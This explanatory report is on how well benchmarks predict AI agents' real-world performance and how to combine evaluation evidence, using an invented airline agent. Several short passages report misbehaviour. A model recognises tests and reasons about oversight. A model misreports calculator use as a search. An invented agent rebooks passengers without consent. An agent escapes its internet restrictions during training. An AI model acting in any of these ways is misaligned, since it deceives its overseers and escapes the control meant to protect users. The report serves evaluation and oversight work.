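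The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so their decisions were strict or inconsistent. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' scores on the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 percentage points.

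The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals don't include. The gap would be roughly 16 points with a baseline at one end of that range and 30 points at the other, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but the maintainers objected to their style or quality. A human developer would normally revise the code after such a review, while the agents had only one attempt. The study therefore estimates how often a project would accept an agent's first attempt, and METR doesn't claim that the agents are unable to write acceptable code. A company that lets agents respond to reviews should expect a higher acceptance rate. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also about a year old.

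METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which METR's own researchers judged much larger changes and also checked for missing tests and documentation. A LessWrong post, *METR Research Update*, reports that, across 18 tasks, the code often worked but wasn't easy to use as it stood.

### Tasks taken from companies

In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the gap between benchmarks and real use by starting with work that companies need done. They spent about a month with each of seven companies and turned the companies' requirements into 94 tasks in six fields. In one task, the agent reads 24 internship applications and selects six people to interview. Its score depends on how well its selection matches the company's real decisions.

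One study tested six models in four commercial agent products. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, 64.41 out of 100, in Claude Code, but scored only 53.45 in Codex. A company that used the Claude Code result to predict how the model would score in Codex would overestimate by about 11 points.

The overall score gives all six fields equal weight, which is unlikely to match any company's mix of tasks. Scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources (HR). Based on these two figures, a company with nine HR tasks for every research task would expect a score of about 33. Even that may overstate the agents' ability, because guessing can earn points. If the company in the internship task interviewed six people, an agent that chose at random would score 25 on average.

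Lu and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence of a substantial gap between research and production. The scores alone can't show this, because any sufficiently hard benchmark produces low scores. A direct comparison would need research tasks of similar difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged many of the answers, including its own, which is a reason to distrust its lead over other models. It is less of a reason to distrust the comparison between Claude Code and Codex, because the same model wrote the answers in both.

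### More code, but few more releases

Useful work on one step may do little for the final outcome. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers saved 180% more code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

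The 180% increase in code changes includes the effect of agents that work unsupervised, which the 30% increase in releases leaves out. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers didn't calculate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software themselves. Without them, the increase in code changes is about 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that AI output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose a stage of production depends equally on the supply of code X and human effort H, both of which start at 1. (The equal weights are only for illustration.) Its output is then

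Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the supply of code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have adopted them because a busy project was about to start. Demirer and colleagues checked that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also didn't measure software quality directly. Still, the airline should measure when passengers get a seat, because an agent that proposes flights three times as fast won't help much if every change waits for the same supervisor.

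### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an airline's agent breaks a rule in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and 3% of those it classifies as real. If it classifies 99% of tests correctly, the airline will measure a rate of about 1%. If it misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, the rate with passengers will be 2.9%. The airline couldn't correct this difference by matching the types of request in its tests more closely to those passengers make.

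Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can recognise tests. They gave a separate copy of the model finished conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also checked how often the copy in the conversation had reasoned about how others were overseeing or judging it.

| Source of the conversation | Copy calls it a test | Reasoning about oversight |
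|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Real conversation with a newly generated last reply | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME mathematics problems | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. The AIME results show that a model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it during the test. The model recognised nearly all of those conversations as tests but rarely reasoned about oversight while solving the problems.

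These rates don't show how much recognition changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can investigate that by suppressing the recognition inside the model and checking whether it misbehaves more often. They would need the same controls as in an ablation.

### Replaying real conversations

The second row of the table comes from a method that Williams and colleagues developed to forecast misbehaviour before a release. They take a sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. The share of these replies with a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of that misbehaviour's rate after release.

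OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes using simulated deployment to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the measurements from real use, although they had updated their software after the release. The paper gives the median error across several releases as a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15.

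A much simpler forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. Replay came closer to the actual rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and a test that Williams and colleagues planned in advance showed no overall improvement (p = 0.66). Replay did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases. But a developer learns which rates changed only after the release, so it can't use this to decide which forecast to trust.

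Replay was better than the older practice of testing on prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases where the rate of prohibited content, such as sexual material, changed by a large amount, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, compared with 7 for the older method.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. To find out why such errors occurred, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the mix of conversations were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay itself. That difference accounted for the largest errors, and without it no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about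 2.5. In terms of the airline's formula, the shares of each type were a smaller problem than the assumption that behaviour within a type carries over.

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the replayed and the real conversations. If it misses some forms of deception, the forecast and the measured rate will both be too low and may still agree. Replay also can't measure very rare behaviour, which OpenAI puts at less than one in 200,000 messages.

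Agents are harder to replay because they act on the world. The airline could give its new agent a passenger's message from last winter's storm, but the flights she could have taken have departed, and the agent mustn't change live bookings. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulator had the original session, the code as it was at the time, and records of past tool replies, a model asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones did little better than chance. It picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had none of these aids.

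OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but outsiders can still get a rough estimate this way.

### Trying the system on live requests

In shadow running, the agent receives live requests and logs the bookings it would make, while staff continue to serve the passengers. This lets the airline test the agent on the current mix of requests at no risk to anyone. But the passenger never sees the agent's reply, so the airline can't learn how she would have answered it. The airline also needs someone to judge the cases where the agent and the staff disagree, since the staff may be wrong.

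A staged release starts with a few users. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that run agents. They found that teams release agents to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby. Employees know the company's terms and notice mistakes that customers would miss, so the agent may perform better with them than with customers. The airline would get a fairer estimate from a random 1% of passengers, though a trial in a quiet week would still not show how well the agent performs during a storm.

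In a randomised trial, the airline would assign passengers by chance to the agent or to staff, to find out which does better. With 2,000 passengers in each group and success rates near 87%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.1 percentage points. But the two groups may affect each other. If the agent is faster, it may take the last seats on the evening flight, making the staff's results look worse than they would have without it. The airline could avoid much of this by assigning whole days, rather than individual passengers, to the agent or to staff.

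METR's trial with experienced programmers in early 2025 shows why the comparison is worth making. The leading models could then solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, yet programmers were slower with AI tools than without them, by 19% according to Demirer and colleagues. Such trials have since become harder to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many programmers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task is hard to measure.

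Monitoring continues after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes using models to read how users respond, since an annoyed or puzzled reply can reveal a kind of failure nobody had thought to test for. This method can find new failures but can't show how often they happen, because some users don't notice them and others leave without complaining.

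To estimate a rate, the airline has to check a random sample as well. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a model rate its confidence in each answer. Experts review the doubtful answers and a random share of the others. Suppose the airline does this for 10,000 conversations. Staff review all 1,000 doubtful ones and find 200 failures, then review a random 300 of the other 9,000 and find 6. Those 6 represent about 180 failures among the 9,000, so the overall failure rate is about 3.8%, plus or minus 1.4 points. If the airline counted only the 206 failures staff found, it would report 2.1%.

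Few teams seem to rely on benchmarks. Fifteen of the 20 that Pan and colleagues interviewed had none and used live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring instead. One reason is that benchmarks can take a long time to build. Some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data. In a separate survey, 74% of practitioners said people check their agent's output and 52% said they use a model as judge, but only 31 people answered that question. In the same survey, 68% of the agents run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In production, these companies therefore often observe the combined performance of an agent and a person.

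Pan and colleagues collected their data in 2025, largely through their own professional networks, and focused on agents that had reached at least a pilot. They didn't compare these with failed projects, so the results show what such teams do but not which practices made them succeed.

### When a benchmark does predict use

A benchmark can still predict real use well if its tasks are a recent random sample of real requests, nobody has tuned the system on them, and the grader checks the outcome users care about. Cole and colleagues' results support part of this. In five of the nine tasks where they drew the provided and hidden cases the same way, the scores differed by at most 3.1 points.

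The system and its instructions must also match those used in production. On the aircraft task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when Cole and colleagues told it the time limit was eight hours instead of four, although most of its runs finished within four hours. A difference that seems irrelevant to the tester may therefore change the result.

Ranking models is easier than estimating their performance. When Cole and colleagues ranked the fourteen models by their scores on the provided cases, the order was almost the same as on the hidden ones, with a correlation of 0.96, even though the scores were far too high. An airline choosing between very different agents could therefore rely on such a ranking well before it could trust the 84%. But Gemini 4 Argon ranked fifth on the provided cases and eighth on the hidden ones, because its work fitted the provided cases unusually closely.

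Once the agent is in use, the benchmark also has to predict better than last month's results. In Williams and colleagues' study, the previous model's rates were hard to beat as predictions because many of them changed little between models. The airline will learn most from its benchmark when it is about to change something, such as the model or the agent's permissions, because last month's results may no longer apply.

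The airline should also compare its forecast with the outcome for each type of request. Suppose half of November's requests turn out to be hard, and the agent succeeds on 94% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The overall success rate is 62%, which matches the forecast only because the airline overestimated both the share of hard requests and the agent's success on them. If it then uses the forecast's success rates for a stormy December in which 90% of requests are hard, it will expect 45.5% success and get about 36%.

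## Averaging scores across benchmarks

A company choosing an AI agent may have a dozen benchmark scores for each candidate and want a single number. Averaging is easiest to justify when all the scores come from the same kind of test and measure the same thing.

### Several tests of the same agent

In the invented example, the airline's agent solved 84% of 500 tasks. Suppose two partner airlines use the same agent and test it on their own rebooking tasks, with the same kind of grader. It solves 78% of the first partner's 200 tasks and 70% of the second partner's 100.

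Meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that combines studies, gives more weight to more precise results:

average = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/(vᵢ + τ²)

Here xᵢ is the success rate in test i, and vᵢ is the square of its standard error. The between-study variance, τ², measures how much the true success rates differ across tests.

Setting τ² to zero assumes that all three tests estimate the same success rate and that their results differ only by chance. The airline's own test then gets 69% of the weight, and the average is 81.5%, plus or minus 2.7 points. But the gap between 84% and 70% is almost three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Perhaps the partners' passengers have more complicated journeys. The true rates appear to have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, though three tests allow only a rough estimate. With that value, the weights become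 40%, 34% and 26%, and the average is 78.3%, plus or minus 7.3 points.

The second average instead treats the three true rates as draws from one distribution and estimates the mean of that distribution. A fourth airline could plausibly find a rate ten points higher or lower.

### When the benchmarks are distinct tasks

Neither assumption fits a programming test and a geography quiz, so precision weights can give absurd results. Suppose an agent solves 98 of 100 tasks of one kind and 50 of 100 of another. Standard errors shrink as a score approaches 0% or 100%, so the first score gets 93% of the weight and the weighted average is 94.5%, compared with a plain average of 74%.

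Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, argue for plain averages when tasks are distinct. Their benchmark tests whether language models playing experimental subjects reproduce the findings of 12 published studies of human behaviour. The simulations use the same sample sizes as the original studies, which range from tens to thousands of people. Liu and colleagues give every study equal weight because weighting studies by precision would let the largest dominate the score, even though a model's failure on a smaller study matters just as much.

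Weighting all scores equally is also a choice, and the average may not be close to any of them. In one set-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.43 overall for agreement with the human findings, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.62 in social psychology and 0.26 in strategic games.

Changing the weights can also reverse a comparison, as in this invented one:

| Kind of request | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
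| Date changes | 90 | 70 |
| Cancelled flights | 60 | 68 |
| Refunds | 50 | 58 |
| Plain average | 66.7 | 65.3 |
| Average with the last two kinds counted double | 62.0 | 64.4 |

Agent A is 20 points better at date changes and 8 points worse at both cancelled flights and refunds. It loses its lead in the weighted average once those two each count more than 1.25 times as much as date changes. An airline can take the weights from its own mix of requests, but the publisher of a public index can't, because its readers have different mixes.

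### Two composite indices

A composite index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index does this with fixed weights. Artificial Analysis controls how much each capability counts by selecting the benchmarks and setting the category weights (Lin and Lin, 2026, *Balance of Benchmarks*). If a benchmark has a weight of 10%, a 10-point gain on it raises the index by one point, and a 10-point loss on another benchmark with the same weight cancels that gain. The index predicts average performance on work with exactly the same mix of tasks, but it doesn't show which benchmarks a model's points came from.

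The Epoch Capabilities Index has no prescribed weights. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. If C_m equals D_b, the expected score is 50%. The slope α_b, which psychologists call discrimination, measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores.

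Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method can work with so many missing scores because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. It doesn't penalise a model that has scores only on hard benchmarks, as a plain average of the available scores would.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale, but different slopes. A model at 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that level more clearly. If the two benchmarks' scores are equally noisy, the formula implies that ARC-AGI has about seven times as much influence on where such a model is placed. In effect, the index weights benchmarks by how well they separate models, whether or not anyone needs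 the abilities they test.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says in its *FAQ* that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. For example, it lists GPT-5 mini with medium reasoning effort at about 142. At that setting, the model scored 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath.

The index can predict some results that it doesn't include. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 had enough data for the same comparison, and the median benchmark explained 62% of the variation.

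The index also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability estimate predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company that wants a programming agent should therefore look at the programming scores as well. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings, such as levels of reasoning effort. The company may plan to use a cheaper setting, which could score lower, and a model that evaluators have tried in more settings has had more chances of a lucky result.

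### Whether one general ability is enough

Epoch AI's formula assumes that a single number can represent a model's capability. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested assumptions of this kind on more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Three of the structures they compared show what one general factor can and can't explain:

| What a model's answers depend on | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Prediction of held-out answers (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
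|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The general factor helps explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, and the benchmark factors help predict particular answers. Using both kinds of factor still left some correlations between questions unexplained, including questions from different benchmarks.

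Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by the general factor alone, after adjusting for who had submitted each model and how it had been tuned. The new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's, but only one model was in the top 1% of both. They conclude that the top positions are highly sensitive to noise. Noise probably explains part of the change, but ranking by the general factor also discards real differences in specific skills. The factor for instruction following, for example, depended almost entirely on tuning and hardly at all on size, and a company that needs a model to follow instructions would not want to ignore it. The leaderboard also contains many modified versions of a few base models, so the changes at the top may not carry over to leading commercial models.

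### Overlapping benchmarks and missing scores

If a list contains five mathematics benchmarks and one on history, an equally weighted average gives mathematics five times the weight of history. Lin and Lin measured how much this repetition can distort a ranking. They collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four exact copies and ranked the models again. The copies contain no new information, so an ideal method would leave the ranking unchanged.

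Models moved an average of 5.9 places in the ranking with a plain average of standardised scores, and 1.9 places with equal weights and fitted curves much like Epoch AI's. Lin and Lin then gave less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions resembled many others, which reduced the average movement to 0.6 places, although the largest movement was still 44 places.

Missing scores can undo this correction. Developers had reported only 10.3% of the possible scores. If a benchmark and its four copies each get a fifth of the weight, and a model has a score on only one of them, the group has a fifth of the influence on that model's average that Lin and Lin intended. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, the correction made the ranking less stable than equal weights did (models moved 0.76 places, compared with 0.68). Calculating the weights separately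 for each model, using only the benchmarks it had scores on, reduced the movement to 0.15 places.

A more stable ranking isn't necessarily more accurate. Lin and Lin also used each method to predict how models would rank on held-out benchmarks. In the stricter of two comparisons, the correlation was 0.839 with the correction for overlap and 0.840 with equal weights. Using more benchmarks helped, since ten benchmarks from an older Artificial Analysis list gave a correlation of only 0.804. The evidence for that gain weakened when Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks with inconsistent test settings.

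Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks labelled "bias" may measure different things. If they do, giving them less weight because they share a label would discard independent evidence. If developers tend not to report poor scores, changing the weights cannot make up for the missing scores.

### Rankings are easier to preserve than scores

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes ranking agents on eight benchmarks with fewer tasks, by testing each new agent only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Tasks that nearly all agents solve or fail do little to show which agent is better. If p is the chance of solving a task, the information the result gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%.

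Ndzomga tried several ways of selecting tasks and tested each on agents not used in the selection. With the best method for each test, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.96. Predictions of the scores themselves were much less dependable, explaining 90% of the variation in the easiest test but only 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold and 54% when Ndzomga split the agents at random.

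An unfamiliar scaffold that helps every agent about equally can make the predicted scores wrong without changing the agents' order. If every agent gains 10 points, for example, every predicted score is 10 points too low. In Ndzomga's hardest test for rankings, the selected tasks still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The other 10% are probably mostly pairs with similar scores, such as the finalists a company is choosing between.

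A stable ranking may still be a poor guide to how models perform on a company's own work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) tested 35 model configurations, nearly all open models, on routine office tasks such as organising files and querying databases. It used 19 question templates, each in 30 randomised versions. Roig reports that rankings on traditional benchmarks predicted the results poorly, and that newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones.

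Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which developed the benchmark. The office tasks are themselves a test, so the study doesn't show which ranking better predicts results in a real office. Zhu, by contrast, found that leading models' scores on other benchmarks predicted their scores on work-like benchmarks well. The two studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right. A company can check which result applies to it by running a few candidate models on its own tasks.

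### Local failures that barely move an average

An agent can lose an entire function while its average hardly changes. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, showed this with an agent that takes food and drink orders. They wrote 238 tests, most of them for single components of the agent's software, and grouped them by component. The agent passed all of them. Zhang and colleagues then broke seven components, one at a time. Five of the results were:

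| Component broken | Change in its own tests (points) | Change in all tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting requests outside the agent's job | −36.4 | −1.7 |
| Deciding when to escalate | −50.0 | −4.6 |
| Blocking unwanted input | −63.2 | −5.0 |
| Splitting a request into steps | −90.9 | −5.9 |
| Matching words to catalogue items | −95.2 | −26.5 |

The small overall changes are mostly a matter of arithmetic. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) shows that a fault reaching b tests that the agent used to pass can lower the pass rate of a suite of N tests by at most b/N. The component that rejects requests has 11 tests of its own, so even if all of them failed, the overall rate would fall by only 4.6 points. The fault in matching words to catalogue items had a much larger effect because it changed the results in nine groups. When Zhang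 and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 16 tests for another business, each group was a larger share of the total, and the overall rate fell by 6 to 38 points.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a component's tests should be expected to fail when someone breaks that component. Their more useful finding is that each of the six faults with small overall effects changed the results in at most three groups, so the group scores helped narrow down the cause. But they chose the faults themselves, and accidental faults may affect more groups.

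They also suggest that a drop of 1.7 points could be hard to distinguish from the variation between runs. That could easily happen in a test of a complete agent, but not in this suite, which doesn't call a language model and gives the same result every time. Suppose 12 of the 420 tasks that the airline's agent solved involve passengers who use wheelchairs. An update makes the agent fail all 12 but also lets it solve 12 others. The score is still 84%, but the agent can no longer help any of those passengers.

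*CASPER* (2026) cites an earlier argument for tracking such changes by slice, meaning a group of related cases on which the model performs uniformly well or badly. A single failed case may be due to chance, and the overall score is too coarse to show these changes. But small slices give noisy results. If the airline compares 20 slices before and after a harmless update, using the usual 5% significance threshold, it should expect about one false alarm. It can retest a suspicious slice on new tasks before rejecting the update.

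### When to report an average

An average is legitimate if its publisher can say what quantity it estimates. An average that gives more weight to more precise results can estimate a single success rate measured by several tests, or the mean of a distribution of success rates. An average weighted by a company's mix of requests estimates how often an agent will succeed on those requests, if it does as well on them as on the test tasks. A composite index can support broad comparisons between models and over time, but it can't show that a model is good enough for a particular job. None of this justifies averaging a benchmark score with a fault-recovery rate or the share of rules a system follows.

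Anyone who publishes an average should also give the separate scores, the number of tasks behind each, the weights and the margin of error. If the average is used to rank systems, readers also need to know which scores are missing and how much the weights can change before the ranking changes. For the two invented agents above, that means giving the factor of 1.25 along with the winner.

Some results need their own minimum score, because a high score elsewhere can't make up for a low one. If the airline must be able to help passengers who use wheelchairs, it should reject an update that fails them, even if the average rises. It should also list the kinds of request it hasn't tested. Zhang and colleagues' software marks a group without tests as uncovered instead of giving it 100%. Four of their 23 groups had no tests, including the one for the agent's memory.

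## Combining evidence from different methods

The invented airline now has to choose between agent A, which it has tested so far, and agent B, a new candidate.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks solved | 84% | 80% |
| Injected faults handled (plain average of three types) | 65% | 89% |
| Written rules with no violation found | 39 of 40 (97.5%) | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
| Average of the three | 82.2% | 82.2% |

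The averages are the same, but the one rule A broke forbids rebooking a passenger without her consent. B's nine violations all concern message format, such as where the booking reference should appear.

### Why there is no common average

One percentage is the share of tasks, which the airline's staff designed. Another is the share of faults, which an engineer chose. The third is the share of rules, tested in conversations that a tester wrote to provoke violations. The engineer also altered the tools' replies, while the other two tests did not change the agent's environment. So 82.2% is not the success rate for any group of passengers or requests.

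The tie also depends on how the airline counted, and either of two reasonable changes to the scoring would break it without any change in how the agents behave. Suppose B handles 90% of timeouts, 90% of malformed replies and 87% of false confirmations. If the airline weights the faults by how often they occur, as it should for an estimate of overall coverage, A handles 91% of them and B 90%, and A's overall score is 90.8% to B's 82.5%. If the airline instead keeps the unweighted fault averages but merges the nine formatting rules into one, each agent passes 31 of 32 rules, and B's overall score is 88.6% to A's 82.0%.

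The three results also measure overlapping things. The benchmark's grader checks only the final state of the database, so A gets credit for a correct rebooking that the passenger never agreed to. If 25 of A's 420 successes were like that, its success rate within the rules would be 79%, slightly below B's if B had no such cases.

An ablation effect can't be part of the average. Disabling the attention head in the earlier example had an effect of 0.41 nats, and nats have no maximum to treat as a perfect score. Converting the effect to a percentage wouldn't help, because a larger effect doesn't mean a better system. If the same experiment on B gave 0.20 nats, the reason might be that B's model spreads the copying over more heads.

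El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that much of the confusion about benchmarks comes from treating different aims as interchangeable. A developer checking whether an update broke something needs to know how a score changed, while a buyer needs a ranking. The airline mainly needs to decide what the agent may do.

### Starting from the claim

A better approach is to write down the claim first. The airline's claim might be that, from November, the agent may rebook passengers from cancelled flights without asking staff. The managers then list the conditions that must hold for the claim to be true, and match each result to the condition it bears on.

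| What must hold | Evidence | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough passengers get a suitable seat | Benchmark, adjusted for the real mix of requests | 84% before adjustment | 80% before adjustment |
| The agent never rebooks without consent | Conformance test of that rule | Violation found | No violation found |
| The agent rarely promises a seat that doesn't exist | Fault injection with false confirmations | Handles 10% | Handles 87% |
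| Staff can take over when the agent gets stuck | None | Untested | Untested |

A fails the second condition, and a higher score in another row can't make up for that. Its 4-point lead in the first row may not be real, since the margin of error on the difference is about 4.8 points unless the airline compares the agents task by task. B's formatting errors don't affect any of the four conditions, though they would if another program had to read the messages.

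The table doesn't show that B is acceptable either. The tester found no consent violation in the cases he tried, but that is weak evidence of how often one would occur. Nobody has tested the handover to staff, and averaging the available scores could not have revealed that gap.

The ablation has no row because it doesn't directly support any of the conditions. It could still suggest a test. If the head copies booking references, the engineer might try messages that contain two references.

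The airline might prefer to repair A, for example by having the scaffold block every change until the passenger answers "yes" to a message stating the new flight and price. But A with this safeguard is a new system under test, so the airline would have to rerun both the consent test and the benchmark. The benchmark result could change because an agent that has to wait for a "yes" may finish fewer tasks.

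### The table in the Metis paper

Yu (2026), in *Metis*, published a table of this kind. Metis is a runtime, the part of a scaffold that decides whether and in what order to carry out the actions a model proposes. The table has eight claims, each with its evidence and the limit of what that evidence supports. Five of them are:

| Claim | Evidence | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Metis checks permission before an action takes effect | Software tests and ten decisions over five routes | Handwritten cases; Metis carried out none of the actions |
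| Metis schedules tool calls correctly | 30 pairs of runs, with and without its scheduling | One runtime and one workload |
| Every tool call gets a recorded result | Ten cases, including injected faults and restarts | Record-keeping within the running program; three cases exposed problems |
| A sub-agent has narrower powers than its parent | One comparison with and without two protections | Both protections together; no isolation from the host computer |
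| Metis works with several providers' models | Software tests and three trials with each of five models | One simple file-reading task |

The fault tests narrowed the claims. In one case, a tool wrote some data and then failed, and the partial change remained, so Yu doesn't claim that Metis can undo an action. In another, two tool calls shared an identifier, and the records no longer matched each call to its own result.

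The comparison in the fourth row is an ablation in the looser sense of removing software components. With both protections on, Metis blocked an unauthorised action and hid all five tools that could have bypassed the restriction. With both off, it allowed the action and left all five tools visible. Yu removed the two protections together, so the result can't show whether either one alone would have been enough.

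The permission check was right in all ten cases, but only five of them called for a refusal. Those five weren't a random sample of real unauthorised requests, so the result doesn't set an upper limit on how often Metis would wrongly admit such requests. Even a random sample of five would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that the rate was at most 45%.

The table shows which experiment to doubt if a particular claim turns out to be false. However, the eight claims don't together support a broader one, such as that a company can safely use Metis on its code. Yu warns that the results establish neither the model's competence nor general safety. A company that needs the broader claim would have to state it and work out which rows the table would need to support it. It would also want someone else to repeat the tests, since Yu both built and evaluated the system, and had not yet released the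 supporting files when the paper appeared.

Evidence from separate studies is also hard to combine. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) reviewed 15 research papers and nine official documents on AI agents. They declined to pool the benchmark scores because the benchmarks differ in task assumptions, scoring and units. Instead, they coded each source for what it measures, where it applies controls and what kind of evidence it offers, then looked for mismatches.

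The main gap Koch and Wellbrock found is that evaluations measure outcomes and governance documents state obligations, but neither identifies the point at which software should stop a particular action. They propose four questions for finding that point: can the software observe the event, can it decide whether the rule applies, can it intervene in time, and can someone reconstruct afterwards what happened? The airline's consent rule passes all four once "consent" is defined as a "yes" to a specific message. A rule that the agent should be considerate fails the second. Koch and Wellbrock chose their sources for relevance and don't claim to cover the whole literature, so a different selection might have revealed different gaps.

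### Safety cases

A safety case is the formal version of a claim-to-evidence table. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for AI and expects that a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

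Much of that length is the reasoning that connects the parts, which the airline's table lacks. The table lists four conditions but doesn't argue that they are sufficient. In a safety case, the airline would have to argue that they are, and that the evidence under each condition is enough to establish it.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training. It proposes requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. Such a run can do harm before anyone uses the finished model. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra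 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

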